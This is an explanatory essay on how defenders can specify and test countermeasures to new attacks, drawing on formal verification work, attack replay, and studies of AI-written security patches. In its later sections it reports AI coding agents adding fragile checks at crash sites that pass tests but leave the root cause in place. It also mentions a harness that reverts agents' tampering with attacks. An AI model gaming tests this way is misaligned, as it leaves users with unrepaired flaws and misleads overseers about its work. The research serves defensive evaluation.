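# Specifying Correct Countermeasures to Unanticipated Threats

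## What a specification is, and what a new threat leaves unspecified

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer system behaves as its designers intend. Such a proof first requires a specification, which is a precise statement of which behaviours are acceptable. Engineers have verified compilers, operating-system kernels and messaging protocols in this way, but the work is slow. According to the essay *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, the proof for the C compiler CompCert took six person-years and the proof for the seL4 kernel took twenty.

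A countermeasure is any change that someone makes to stop an attack, such as a patch, a filter, a configuration change, a shutdown or a switch to a backup. Engineers can in principle verify a countermeasure against a specification, as they would any other part of a system, but they often have to respond to a new attack before anyone understands it well enough to write one. They then have to check something else, such as that the captured attack no longer works or that ordinary users see no change. People disagree about which of these checks to trust most.

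### A service with a missing check

Consider a service that holds ten records, numbered 0 to 9, and returns record n when a client asks for number n. The number can be any non-negative whole number, and the service never checks it. Request 12 therefore reads past the last record and returns a secret key that happens to sit nearby in memory. Other out-of-range requests return whatever lies at the corresponding place, also without a crash. One morning the operators find request 12 in their logs, with the key in the response. Their engineers propose five countermeasures:

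- A returns an error for every number outside 0 to 9.
- B returns an error for 12 only.
- C returns an error to every request.
- D returns an error for every number above 8.
- E returns record 0 for every number outside 0 to 9.

The odder ones have counterparts in real software. *DeepDiff* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026), a study of how to check AI-written security patches, mentions naive patches that reject all inputs, as C does, or that turn inputs into one fixed harmless value, which is close to E. It also works through a flaw in the smart-card software OpenSC, which converted a name into a number and used the number as a position in an array without checking that the array was long enough. One incorrect patch combined C and D. Its test was the wrong way round, so it rejected every valid name, and its new upper limit was off by one, so it would have rejected the last valid value even if the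 test had been right.

### Specification, model, proof and oracle

*Formal Methods for Security* (Basin, 2021) lists three things that someone has to write down for a proof about security: the system, the adversarial environment in which it operates, and the properties it should have. For the record service, these might be the rule by which it answers requests, an attacker who can send any number as often as he likes, and the requirement that no response contains memory from outside the ten records. The mathematical description of the system and its environment is the model, and the required properties are the specification.

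Basin treats an execution of a system as a sequence of states, s₀ s₁ s₂ …, which he calls a trace. A property is a set of acceptable traces, and a system has the property when every trace it can produce is in that set. Many useful properties are invariants, conditions that must hold in every state the system reaches. The requirement about memory outside the ten records is an invariant, and one trace containing request 12 is enough to show that the unpatched service violates it. Showing that a repaired service satisfies it takes an argument about every possible request, because testing can't cover infinitely many numbers. If the service reads memory only after confirming that n is at most 9, two cases cover every request. For n up to 9 it reads a record, and for larger n it reads nothing.

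Such an argument can be flawless and still mislead. Basin stresses that people verify properties of models, and that the real system may differ from its model. His example is a computer whose access controls keep out a remote attacker but do nothing against someone who removes the disk and reads it elsewhere. The specification can also be wrong or incomplete. Some verification tools return a counterexample when a proof fails, which helps expose a badly stated requirement, but Basin observes that they don't help with a requirement nobody thought of. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* cites a 2024 paper that reports ten specification bugs in real libraries, including an encryption library from Amazon's cloud business. Cade Metz, reporting for the New York Times on start-ups that want AI to verify the world's software, notes that someone must first specify how an application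 should behave, and that designers cannot foresee everything that will go wrong in use.

Most software has no formal specification, so its testers rely on an oracle, a procedure that decides whether an observed behaviour counts as a failure. Barr, Harman and colleagues survey the options in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. A tester can compare the system with an earlier version, watch for obvious faults such as crashes, or ask a person. They call an oracle sound if it accepts a behaviour only when the "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that is always right, would accept it too. Sarker and Lahiri use an oracle that reports a failure when the program crashes or when a memory-checking tool raises an alarm. An oracle that checked only for crashes would be unsound for the record service, because request 12 reveals the key without causing a crash.

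### Safety, liveness and the system that does nothing

Specifications contain two kinds of requirement that differ in an important way. A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens, and a liveness property is a requirement that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. Write σ for an infinite execution and σᵢ for its first i states. P is a safety property if

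for every σ not in P, there is an i such that no continuation of σᵢ is in P.

A violation therefore shows up at a definite moment, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair it. Once the key has left the record service, no later good behaviour brings it back. P is a liveness property if

every finite execution α has some continuation that is in P.

No finite stretch of behaviour can show that a system violates a liveness property. One example is "every request eventually gets a response", since the response might still come after any delay.

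Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property of this kind is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In their proof, P̄ is the smallest safety property that contains P, and L contains every execution except those that are in P̄ but not in P. The executions in both P̄ and L are then exactly those in P. L must be a liveness property, because if some finite execution had no continuation in L, all its continuations would be in P̄ but not in P, and removing them from P̄ would leave a smaller safety property that still contained P. For example, the record service may be required to answer every request for a number from 0 to 9 with that record. This requirement combines the safety property that no such request ever gets any other response with the liveness property that each one eventually gets a response.

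A specification that lists only safety properties leaves out that second half, and the omission matters a good deal for countermeasures. The standard example is mutual exclusion, the requirement that two processes never use a shared resource at the same time. Lamport notes in the tutorial *Liveness* that an algorithm trivially satisfies this requirement if no process ever gets to use the resource.

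The general result follows from the definition of safety in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* (Lamport, 2019). Halting an execution after a finite beginning means repeating the last state of that beginning forever. An execution satisfies a safety property exactly when all of its halted beginnings do. If an execution of the record service satisfies every safety property on a list, then so does its shortest halted beginning, which is the initial state repeated forever. In that execution, the service never answers anyone. A specification made up only of safety properties therefore accepts a service that never answers anyone whenever it accepts a working one that starts in the same state.

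This definition applies only to properties for which repeating a state makes no difference, and some requirements that Alpern and Schneider count as safety properties do forbid idleness. One is freedom from deadlock, where the bad thing is the deadlock itself. A deadline such as "every request gets a response within one second" is also a safety property, because one second of silence is enough to show a violation. Lamport's example is a program that must finish within a billion years, and Basin remarks that people in security usually want a time limit anyway, since a promise that a server will respond eventually is of little use. Stating a deadline requires a clock in the model, and a service that sits still while the clock runs is no longer repeating a state. So the claim in the newsletter Computer Things that a system which just sits there satisfies all safety properties is a little too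 strong, since it holds only for sets of safety properties that do not forbid idleness.

A deadline alone also specifies little, because an error message that arrives within the second meets it. To rule out such responses, someone has to specify that request n gets record n for every n from 0 to 9, which requires knowing what the service is for.

### What a full specification of a countermeasure would contain

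A full specification of a countermeasure would have three requirements:

- The attack no longer works, and neither do its variants. In the record service, no request of any number brings back memory from outside the ten records.
- Legitimate behaviour continues. A request for n from 0 to 9 still brings back record n.
- Nothing new breaks. The change adds no crash, no fresh way in, and no wrong answer that a client could take for a right one.

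The mention of variants matters a great deal. In *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, written for Google's Project Zero, Maddie Stone (2021) calls a patch correct if it ends all exploitation of a flaw, comprehensive if it applies the fix everywhere the flaw occurs, and complete only if it is both. In her experience, vendors often block only the path that the exploit sample takes. One of her cases closely resembles the record service. In 2019 attackers used a Windows printing component that let them control a memory copy by sending it a message of type 0x75. The 2020 attack differed only in sending type 0x6D, a change almost as simple as moving from request 12 to request 13. *PoCo* (2025) notes that a correct patch must block every exploitable path while an exploit needs only one, which makes the attacker's job easier.

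A single patch can miss more than one of the requirements. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in mruby, an implementation of the Ruby language. The mruby compiler packs the arguments of a call into an array when there are fifteen or more, and the component that later runs the code relies on this. Because of a wrong constant, the compiler sometimes left fifteen arguments unpacked, and the running program then treated an ordinary value as the address of an array. An AI agent added a check where the program crashed, in the routine that assigns to part of a string. This stopped the reported crash, but a variant remained because the equivalent assignment to part of an array could still read memory out of bounds. The new check also let the first argument through when it happened to be a genuine array, and the program then continued with the wrong arguments and silently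 produced a wrong result. The developers had corrected the compiler instead.

Shen and colleagues test for all of this separately. They run each patched program on a collection of related crash-inducing inputs, compare its output on harmless inputs with the output of a reference patch, and check for memory errors on those harmless inputs. They can do this because every flaw in their collection comes with a reference patch that they audited by hand. Sarker and Lahiri point out that a defender facing a new flaw has no such patch.

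### What a defender can know in the first hours

The captured attack is the most obvious thing to know, but even that may not be available. React is a widely used library for building web interfaces, and in December 2025 its users learned of React2Shell, a flaw that let attackers run their own code on a server. On 4 December the security company Rapid7 (2025) urged them to patch at once, but reported that it knew of no working public exploit. Several programs were circulating as exploits for the flaw, but nobody had verified that they worked. A defender who ran one against a patched server and saw it fail would have learned very little about the patch, because the program might have failed on an unpatched server too.

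Variants take longer to find. About a week later, Security Boulevard's *React Fixes Two New RSC Flaws as Security Teams Deal with React2Shell* (2025) reported two more flaws, which researchers had found while testing the patches. One could halt a server and the other could expose source code. The original fix remained effective. React's notice (2025) describes such discoveries as common after a critical flaw, because researchers search the neighbouring code for ways round the first fix. The fix for the server-halting flaw then proved incomplete and was given its own identifier, which is listed in Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief*.

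To get ahead of this process, a defender needs the root cause. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes the usual method, in which an expert reconstructs the cause from the crash report and the exploit's behaviour, then judges whether the patch repairs it. This judgement is usually reliable but laborious, and in the first hours a defender may have neither the expert nor the time. It is probably even harder to establish whether the patch has broken something new, because there is no clear limit to what must be checked, and a subtle new weakness, unlike a crash, may produce no visible sign.

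The defender knows most about legitimate behaviour, since it existed before the attack. They have a running system, perhaps a test suite, and a record of ordinary clients' requests and the responses they received. This knowledge also has gaps, because the old system's behaviour is not always correct. Sarker and Lahiri found security fixes in which developers deliberately changed how a program treated inputs that had never crashed it.

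The operators of the record service are in roughly this position on the first morning. They know that request 12 returns the key, but nobody has tried request 13. They have logs of ordinary requests and the records returned, but if no client has asked for record 9 lately, they can't tell from the logs that 9 is a legitimate number.

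## Specifying what the system is for instead of what the attack does

The operators of the record service can write down what the service is for without knowing anything about request 12. Adam Chlipala, a professor of computer science at MIT, argues in *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* (2026) that such a description is enough to rule out a large class of attacks, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

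Chlipala has in mind attacks that make a system run the attacker's code. Engineers know many ways to do this. Input that overflows its space in memory can overwrite nearby machine code, a web form can carry commands to the database behind it, and return-oriented programming builds an attack from pieces of the program's own legitimate code. A specification that listed the forbidden techniques would always be out of date, so Chlipala would state only what the program should do.

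### The argument from one forbidden behaviour

The argument has three premises:

1. The specification forbids at least one behaviour that a program running on the system could produce. Chlipala calls this behaviour BAD.
2. An attacker who can run any code he likes can run a program that produces BAD.
3. A proof that the system meets the specification covers everything the system can do, whatever input anyone sends it.

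Suppose some input let an attacker run his own code. The system could then produce BAD, so it would not meet the specification, and nobody could have proved that it does. A system with a valid proof therefore has no such input, and nobody needs to know how the attacker would have got in to prove this.

Chlipala's example is an internet service that adds positive numbers. Its specification might require the right sum for every request, or a much weaker one might require only that every output be positive. An attacker who could run his own code could make the service return zero, which violates both specifications. *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs* (Chlipala, 2018) had already made the point with a program that finds the shortest path through a network. One could prove that the program returns a shortest path, that it returns some path, or merely that every point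 in its answer belongs to the network. All three claims are false if an attacker can overflow the program's memory and take control.

Basin's definition of a property as a set of traces makes the reasoning precise. Let R be the set of traces the system can produce, S the set the specification accepts, and T the set from which an attack lets the attacker choose. The attacker works through the system, so every trace in T is also in R. A proof establishes that every trace in R is also in S. Together these give

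T ⊆ R ⊆ S.

If the attacker can run any code, T contains BAD and S doesn't, so the attack and the proof can't both exist. If the attack is weaker and T lies entirely within S, the specification allows everything the attacker can bring about, so the proof doesn't stop him.

### Systems that have such a proof

Chlipala notes that specialists already know the argument, for instance from discussions of the seL4 kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that decides which programs may use which memory and devices, so whoever takes it over controls everything that runs on it. seL4 is a small kernel of roughly 8,000 lines of C. In 2009 its developers finished a proof that the C code does only what an abstract specification allows. The specification describes the effect of each request a program can make to the kernel. Although it has no clause about injected code, the proof rules out code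 injection, because a kernel running an attacker's code could do things that no request is supposed to cause. Later proofs, for some processors, extended the result to the compiled machine code and showed that the kernel stops programs from reading or changing data without permission.

The developers state that all this depends on the hardware working as they describe it. They also assume that the short stretches of assembly code, the code that starts the kernel, and the management of the processor's caches are correct, and that no device writes directly to memory, bypassing the kernel. Their proof about reading data doesn't cover what a program can learn from timing. When someone on the project's mailing list asked about leaks through hardware state that the formal model omits, Gernot Heiser (2021) replied that the remedy was to reset that state fully, and that he was working on a paper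 showing that this is feasible and adds little overhead.

The post's other example is a small internet-connected device. Its specification described how a network protocol was meant to work and never mentioned botnets, which are networks of hijacked machines. The proof still showed that no malicious packet could take over the device and add it to a botnet.

Chlipala has helped to verify two devices of roughly this size. The first is a lightbulb controller. *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues, 2021) treats its application, drivers, compiler and processor as one mathematical object and proves that they behave correctly together. According to a talk summary from the programming-language conference PLDI (2020), the team also checked that the verified hardware worked with ordinary software and the verified software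 with ordinary hardware. The second device, described in *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server* (Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, 2024), opens a model garage door for anyone who holds the right cryptographic key. Its proof covers all the device's software but not the processor.

A proof about a program means little if the compiler is faulty. Proving the layers together addresses this problem and also reduces the number of specifications that have to be right. The proofs of a program and its compiler both rely on a definition of the programming language, which can be as long as a book, and mistakes in it are easy to miss. In another post, *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, Chlipala explains that such mistakes can't spoil a proof of the whole stack, because the definition is only an intermediate step in that proof. If the definition includes a guarantee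 that the compiler doesn't meet, the compiler's proof fails, and if it omits one that the program needs, the program's proof fails. Only the top specification, of what the device should do, and the bottom one, of what it runs on, still have to be right. For the garage-door server, the published paper states the top-level requirement in terms of machine code, network packets and the mathematics of the cryptography, and a reader can check that statement without trusting any of the tools in between.

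The bottom specification can also cause problems. According to the summary of a talk at the seL4 Summit (2026), many driver bugs come from breaking a device's communication rules, and the datasheets describing those rules are often wrong or incomplete. The speakers extract the rules from the hardware design instead. They can do this because their chip is open source, which isn't true of most chips.

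Most importantly, the argument applies only to what the proof covers. In February 2026, Symbolic Software reported five vulnerabilities in CE Labs' partly verified cryptographic libraries. According to Symbolic Software's own account of the dispute, *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), CE Labs replied that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Even if CE Labs is right, its customers were also using the unverified code.

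### Attacks that fall short of a takeover

Request 12 gave the attacker a few bytes of memory but no control over the service. The strength of the specification matters a great deal against this kind of attack.

Suppose each record is under 100 bytes, an out-of-range request returns a piece of memory the same size as a record, and the engineers have proved only that every reply is under 100 bytes. An attacker who could run his own code could send a longer reply, so the proof rules out a takeover. But a client can still send request 12 and receive a 32-byte key without violating the specification. In the notation above, T contains only short replies, so it is a subset of S. The unpatched service satisfies this specification, as do all five proposed countermeasures, including the one that refuses every request.

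If the service is written in C, the language offers some protection. Chlipala explains that C leaves the effect of reading past the end of a sequence undefined, so a compiler may do anything with a program that does this. A proof that relies on the rules of C must therefore show that no such read occurs, and even the proof about 100-byte replies would fail on the unpatched service. But this protection is easily lost. If the key were stored in the same array as the records, at position 12, reading it would be valid C and the proof would succeed.

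Chlipala claims more in 2026 than he did in 2018. He now writes that blocking these attacks is rather easy once we "manage to prove much of anything at all". In the 2018 article, he claimed that almost any theorem rules out the *most common* vulnerabilities, because overflows and injected code give the attacker so much power. The older wording is safer because it doesn't suggest that a weak theorem would stop a leak.

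The 2026 post also extends the argument to attackers who corrupt a system's stored data, its sensor readings, the logic that controls its actions, or the training data of one of its components. Chlipala reasons that either the corrupted part was unimportant or the attacker can use it to break the specification. He imagines a shopping agent with a bug that makes it repeat the last order forever. This violates the requirement to place only orders that the user has approved. It also violates the looser requirement to stay within the credit-card limit, because a proof has to cover the case where the repeated order is very large. The reasoning is sound if "unimportant" means unimportant to the specification. An attacker who could only replace an order with another at the same price could send the customer the wrong goods without ever breaking the spending limit.

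A specification that states the record service's whole purpose does much better. It requires each request from 0 to 9 to return the record with that number and every other request to return an error. Countermeasure B fails because request 13 still reads memory, C and D fail because they refuse record 9, and E fails because it returns a record where there should be an error, so only A passes. The engineers could have written this specification without having seen request 12. If they had tried to prove that the service met it before the attack, the proof would have failed and led them to the flaw.

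Yet it puts no limit on how long a reply may take. If the delay depended on the secret key, an attacker who measured enough delays could work out the key even though every reply was correct. Chlipala concedes that designers sometimes overlook a whole dimension, such as timing. In 2018, shortly after the Spectre and Meltdown attacks had used timing to extract secrets, he proposed attaching a time to every observable action in the model. Engineers could then write requirements about timing, but only if someone had already realised that timing matters. Because of leaks like this, the LessWrong post *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* recommends formal verification as one layer of defence among several.

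### Systems that nobody can specify

This all assumes someone can write down what the system is for. Mike Dodds, a principal scientist at Galois, a formal methods research consultancy, thinks nobody can do this for most systems. In *Specifications Don't Exist*, he distinguishes difficult tasks from merely expensive ones. Verifying the compiler GCC would be extremely expensive, but engineers know how to do it because they have verified a compiler before. Verifying a web browser is difficult because nobody can say precisely what a browser is, so nobody knows what to prove.

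The most useful formal specifications, in Dodds's experience, often have five characteristics:

- They are mathematically clean, so a fairly simple set of mathematical notions is enough to write them.
- They are easy to reason about, and people can use them to understand the system.
- They are encapsulated. The system has a clear boundary, and the specification describes what happens there.
- The system's designers and users broadly agree that it should match the specification.
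- They are stable, and change little when the system does.

Compilers and kernels fit this description well. A compiler translates a program from one language into another, and nearly everyone agrees that the two versions should behave the same way. Adding a new optimisation doesn't change that requirement. A kernel handles a limited set of requests at a clear boundary. Dodds suggests that the real specification for a browser may be a collection of stories about what users want to do, and those are very hard to express formally. He adds that even compilers and kernels are easy to specify only because researchers have spent half a century working out how to do it.

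Most systems have informal specifications, and usually too many of them. When Dodds asks clients for theirs, he may receive two slides or a 7,000-page requirements document. If Galois then finds that the system departs from it, the client often says the difference doesn't matter, or that the team changed that part six months ago. When asked whether a specification should allow a particular behaviour, clients tend to say they have never thought about it. Similarly, perhaps nobody had decided before the attack that the record service should follow the rule "All others return an error", and the engineer who proposed E would have decided differently.

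The PDF document format has proved hard to formalise, even though it has a well-maintained standard, a huge stock of examples and many programs that read it. Galois spent several years trying in SafeDocs, a project of the American defence research agency DARPA. Its researchers worked closely with the association that maintains the standard, and they built a new language, DaeDaLus, for describing the format. In a large collection of PDF files, they could recognise some as malicious and some as conforming tightly to the standard, but they couldn't classify the majority either way.

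Dodds traces the problem to incentives. People whose PDF won't open blame the program that reads it, so every PDF reader repairs faulty files, each a little differently, and two readers can interpret the same file in different ways. The specification Galois ended up with matched neither what real readers do nor what its writers thought they should do, and Dodds sees no clear way to a better one. This is one company's account of its own project, and a file format is unusual in that many independent programs have to agree on it, whereas the owner of a single service can decide what it should do. But the attempt failed even though few systems start with a standard as well kept as PDF's.

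### Where the two positions meet

Dodds and Chlipala disagree less than their titles suggest. Dodds denies that most systems have a complete and coherent specification, but Chlipala's argument requires only a specification that forbids something, and Dodds accepts that those exist. One of his examples is the guarantee that a program in the safe part of the Rust language makes no memory errors, whatever else it does. He also thinks that most systems obey some formal specification in their core functions, and that the problems arise outside those functions. Chlipala expects that a superintelligent AI system with wide freedom to make plans could not be specified concisely. He also admits that nobody can prove in advance that learned components won't surprise us.

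How much a partial specification can help secure a large system is still disputed. A browser runs strangers' code by design, so its specification would have to define the limits of what that code can do. "No web page can read the user's documents" would be enough for Chlipala's argument. But somebody would still have to prove it about millions of lines of code, and the proof would need an internal specification for every component that bears on it. By Chlipala's reasoning, mistakes in those internal specifications would do no harm, but people would still have to write them, and they often can't say what their components should do.

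AI may make proofs take much less work. Dodds predicts that engineers would then verify every compiler and microkernel and get stuck, because no AI can tell them what they should want a system to do. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, also expects the difficulty to move from proving to specifying. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* puts more weight on a different obstacle, the lack of any infrastructure for combining proofs made with different tools.

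### A countermeasure for a system without a specification

Dodds lists the running system itself as one kind of informal specification. The specification of an old system may be whatever it currently does, in which case any change violates it. Taken literally, this would forbid every countermeasure, so the defender has to decide at least which part of the system's behaviour was a mistake.

Galois couldn't specify the PDF format in several years, so nobody will specify a PDF reader in the first hours of an attack. The defender may still be able to specify the countermeasure. He could put the record service behind a small filter that passes on requests 0 to 9 and answers all others with an error. That filter has all five of Dodds's characteristics, and the service itself needs no better specification, provided that no request can reach it by another route.

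A filter for PDF files is much harder to specify. If it accepted only files that strictly conform to the standard, it would reject most of Galois's collection, which is countermeasure D on a very large scale. To do better, someone would have to say which of the doubtful files are legitimate, and Galois could not do that.

Isolation requires less knowledge. The defender runs the PDF reader in a compartment where it can't open a network connection or access the user's other documents. The specification then describes the compartment, so nobody has to define a good PDF. Appel, in *Modular Verification for Computer Security*, describes isolation behind a protection mechanism, such as a kernel's control of memory, as an alternative to analysing the software itself. He warns that the mechanism then needs a proof of functional correctness, not just safety. Such proofs are now possible for kernels,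 cryptography and compilers, which are all on Dodds's list of systems that are natural to specify.

Chlipala's argument applies to the compartment, though it can't apply to the reader. An attacker with a malicious file may take over the reader completely and still be unable to escape the compartment. He can still do anything the reader could do, such as show the user a falsified document. Proving a new kernel correct during an attack would take far too long, so a team that isn't already running a verified one will have to rely on an unverified compartment or some other check.

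## Requiring that the captured attack fail

A team that can't say what its system is for may still have captured the attack. The simplest check is attack replay, which runs the captured attack against the changed system to see whether it still works. The operators of the record service would send request 12 to the repaired version and look for the key in the response.

The result is meaningful only if the same attack works on the unpatched system under the same conditions. Otherwise the attack may fail for reasons unrelated to the countermeasure, as the unverified React2Shell exploits might have done. The operators also need an oracle that detects the leak, since request 12 causes no crash.

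Replaying the attack is quick, and nobody has to state the system's purpose or understand the flaw. A countermeasure that lets the original attack through is certainly wrong. But all five candidates for the record service pass this test. A, B, C and D answer request 12 with an error and E answers it with record 0, so the key stays secret.

The same thing happens in real software. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. If an archive contained a file with a name such as "../escape.txt", the library would write it outside the directory the user had chosen. In 2016 the developers added a check that the file's full path began with the path of that directory. This stopped the reported attack and every variant that climbed further up the directory tree. But the check compared characters, and "/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f"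 begins with "/tmp/x/target", so an attacker could still write to a neighbouring directory whose name began with the chosen directory's name. The developers closed the gap more than nine years later, mainly by adding a separator to the end of the directory's path before comparing.

### From one attack to every input that reaches the flaw

Researchers looked for something stronger than replay in the early 2000s, when worms were a serious problem. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. In January 2003 the Slammer worm infected most of the vulnerable machines within about ten minutes, too fast for people to respond. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw about six months earlier, but many machines still didn't have it. Automatic defences of the period often searched network traffic for byte sequences taken from a captured attack, and attackers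 could evade them by changing the bytes.

Brumley, Newsome and colleagues (2006), in *Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures*, proposed describing the flaw instead of the attack. Let P be the program and T(P, x) the trace it produces on input x. A vulnerability condition c is a test that classifies each trace as an exploit or as benign. The set of inputs that reach the flaw is then

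L = {x : T(P, x) satisfies c}.

A filter has to classify x without running P. It is perfect if it blocks every input in L and no others. Missing an input in L lets an attack through, and blocking an input outside L turns away a harmless request.

For the record service, c could be "the service reads memory outside the ten records", which makes L the numbers 10, 11, 12 and so on. Countermeasure A blocks exactly these. B blocks only 12, C also blocks 0 to 9, and D also blocks 9. The vulnerability condition therefore rules out B, C and D without requiring anyone to specify what the service is for. It doesn't rule out the fourth bad countermeasure, E, which identifies the right requests but answers them with record 0, because the definition doesn't cover what a client should receive when a request is blocked.

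The result depends heavily on the choice of c, however. Suppose the operators had chosen "the response contains the secret key", and the key is stored only at position 12. Then L contains only 12, and B is a perfect filter. To avoid this mistake, someone has to realise that leaking the key is one case of a more general fault. This was easier with worms, because most of them took control of a program by corrupting its memory, and a condition such as "the program jumps to an address that came from the network" covers many such attacks.

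L is also hard to work out, because no procedure can decide for every program and input whether the run will satisfy c. Brumley and colleagues compared three ways to represent a filter. A copy of the relevant part of the program is exact but may never finish running. A set of logical constraints on the input always gives an answer but follows each loop only a limited number of times. A regular expression, which is a simple text pattern, is fast to match but less precise.

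They also had to decide how many routes through the program to analyse. A filter built only from the route the captured attack took can avoid blocking harmless inputs, but it misses attacks that reach the flaw another way. If the record service also accepted hexadecimal numbers through separate code, a filter derived from "12" might let "0xC" through.

The webmail program Roundcube had a similar problem, according to Help Net Security's *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next* (2026). Attackers could make the mail server send requests to machines on its own private network. In March 2026 the developers blocked links to private addresses, but their check missed domain names that lead to those addresses and other ways of writing the addresses themselves. They closed those gaps in three further fixes, in May, July and August.

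### How Vigilante used replay

A machine that detects a worm can warn others, but they need a way to check the warning, because a false one could make them block legitimate traffic. *Vigilante* (Costa, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2005) solved this problem by having each recipient run the attack for itself.

In their system, some machines run software instrumented to track data arriving from the network. If that data ends up somewhere dangerous, such as in the address of the next instruction, the machine broadcasts an alert. The alert identifies the vulnerable program and includes the captured messages and the position of the bytes that gave the attacker control. A recipient replaces those bytes with ones that should trigger a harmless test function, then sends the messages to an isolated copy of its own program. If the test function runs, the recipient has confirmed that the messages can take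 over the program, without having to trust the alert's sender.

The recipient then builds its own filter by replaying the attack again and recording each condition that the program checks in the messages before failing. The filter blocks later messages that meet all those conditions.

Replay works well in Vigilante because it is used to prove that a program is vulnerable, which takes only one successful attack. Proving that a countermeasure works means showing that it stops every attack, and one failed attack can't establish that. Replay can therefore prove to a machine, without relying on trust, that it needs a filter, but it can't prove that the filter is complete.

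### Treating each patch as a new target

Many systems that write patches automatically use the captured attack twice, first to guide the patch and then to judge it. Iranmanesh and colleagues built P2Patch to avoid this. It uses two AI agents, an exploiter and a patcher:

1. The exploiter receives a description of a known flaw and writes an attack that works on the unpatched program.
2. The patcher changes the program until that attack fails.
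3. The exploiter attacks the patched program, looking for a different way to exploit the same flaw.
4. If it finds one, the patcher has to revise the patch. The new attack joins a permanent list, and the final patch has to block everything on the list.

The last two steps repeat for up to four rounds. A separate program, rather than either agent, judges success. It runs each attack and records whether the attack worked, the patch blocked it, or the run was inconclusive. A timeout or a failed build counts as inconclusive, because otherwise a patch that broke the test equipment would look like a repair. If the exploiter tries to weaken the product or the patcher tries to tamper with the attacks, the program reverses the change. Each final patch must also pass regression tests and a review by two people.

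The team ran P2Patch on 101 known flaws in Java and C/C++ software, using Claude Haiku 4.5 for both agents. In 41 of the 101 runs, the exploiter got past a patch that had already blocked the original attack. Further patching didn't obviously make bypasses harder. Of the 41 patches that reached a second round, 37% were bypassed, as were 53% of the 15 in the third round and 50% of the 8 in the fourth, though the last two groups are small. With three other models in both roles, the share of runs with a bypass ranged from 31% to 47%.

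Iranmanesh and colleagues call 41% an upper bound on bypasses that differ in substance from the old attack, because no automatic check distinguished a new route from the old attack in a new encoding. The distinction matters for measuring how deep the patches' faults went, but probably matters less to a defender, because all of these attacks worked.

The team tested the final patches against human-written attacks that the agents never saw. One set had 324 attacks that the official fixes block. The other had 66 attacks, on 40 of the flaws, that still work after the official fix. For comparison, an agent on the same model wrote patches in a single pass from the description alone, without any attack to test them on.

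| Method | Average share blocked, attacks the official fix stops | Average share blocked, attacks the official fix misses |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass, no attack | 78.1% | 42.1% |
| Replay of one attack | 80.9% | 47.1% |
| Full P2Patch | 84.7% | 62.5% |

The middle row is the most relevant to ordinary attack replay. Requiring the patch to stop one working attack raised both averages only slightly, and neither gain was statistically detectable. This is partly because the scoring gave zero when the system produced no accepted patch, including in two cases where the exploiter never found a working attack. Seeing an attack could also mislead the patcher. For one archive-unpacking flaw, the patcher that had seen an attack closed the route that attack used, while the single-pass patcher closed a wider set of routes. Searching for further attacks produced a detectable gain on both sets and never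 lowered a score.

The full process is still fast enough to use during an incident, taking a median of about 26 minutes per flaw. It cost an average of $2.09, against $0.45 for a single pass. Only 76 of the 101 flaws ended with a patch that blocked every attack in the first set. Iranmanesh and colleagues describe the result as tested rather than proven, because a search that finds no further attack may have stopped too soon.

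In the record service, an exploiter would very likely try request 13 and so eliminate B. But further attacks would never eliminate C, D or E, because those three never return memory from outside the records. A countermeasure that blocks too much will pass any test made up only of attacks. P2Patch relies on its regression tests and human reviewers to catch such countermeasures.

### Why a 97.3% pass rate can mislead

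Shen and colleagues measured how much a single replay can miss. They first tested Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, with the 300 tasks in SEC-bench, an older collection of flaws in C and C++ programs. SEC-bench supplies one crash-causing input for each flaw. Codex passed 97.3% of the tasks.

They distrust this figure partly because the flaws are public, so the model may have seen the developers' patches in training. To test for this, they designed a similarity measure that compares the edits and the surrounding code but ignores comments and the wording of error messages. On average, 25% of the patches from the agents they tested were extremely similar to the developers' own. This similarity makes the pass rate hard to interpret, though it doesn't prove memorisation, since there may be only a few natural ways to write a short bounds check.

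The other reason is that agents often patch the place where the program crashes instead of the place where the fault arises. A crash report lists the functions that were running at the time. In 92 of the tasks, the developers fixed the fault outside those functions, yet 64% of Codex's patches for these tasks changed a listed function and still passed. The mruby patch that moved a check to the crash site is one example. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet also found models adding fragile checks that satisfied the tests but left the root cause in place.

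Shen and colleagues built PatchBench to make both shortcuts harder. Its 213 tasks include only flaws whose proper repair lies outside the functions in the crash report. They moved old flaws into newer versions of the same software and altered the surrounding code so that a memorised patch would no longer fit. They tested eleven agents, including the top three systems from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge.

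The three best agents passed more than 97% of the tasks when the only test was the original attack. When the test used several automatically generated crash-causing inputs per flaw, they passed 75% to 82%. When the patched program also had to behave correctly on benign inputs and pass the project's own tests, they passed about half. Across all eleven agents, testing with the original attack alone inflated the success rate by a factor of 1.83 on average.

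Because PatchBench selects flaws that a check at the crash site won't repair, these agents may do better on ordinary flaws. The gap between the tests is therefore more informative than the final score. For the best agents, adding more attacks lowered the pass rate by roughly 15 to 22 percentage points, and checking behaviour lowered it by roughly another 25 to 32. Even a much better collection of attacks would have missed more than half of the bad patches that passed the single replay.

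### Patches bypassed after release

LiteLLM is software that companies use to connect their systems to various AI models. In 2026, researchers at the security company TrendAI examined the fix for a LiteLLM flaw they had reported. The version history showed that the developers had used AI to write the fix. According to the Swedish news site etn.se, the researchers bypassed it in less than a second.

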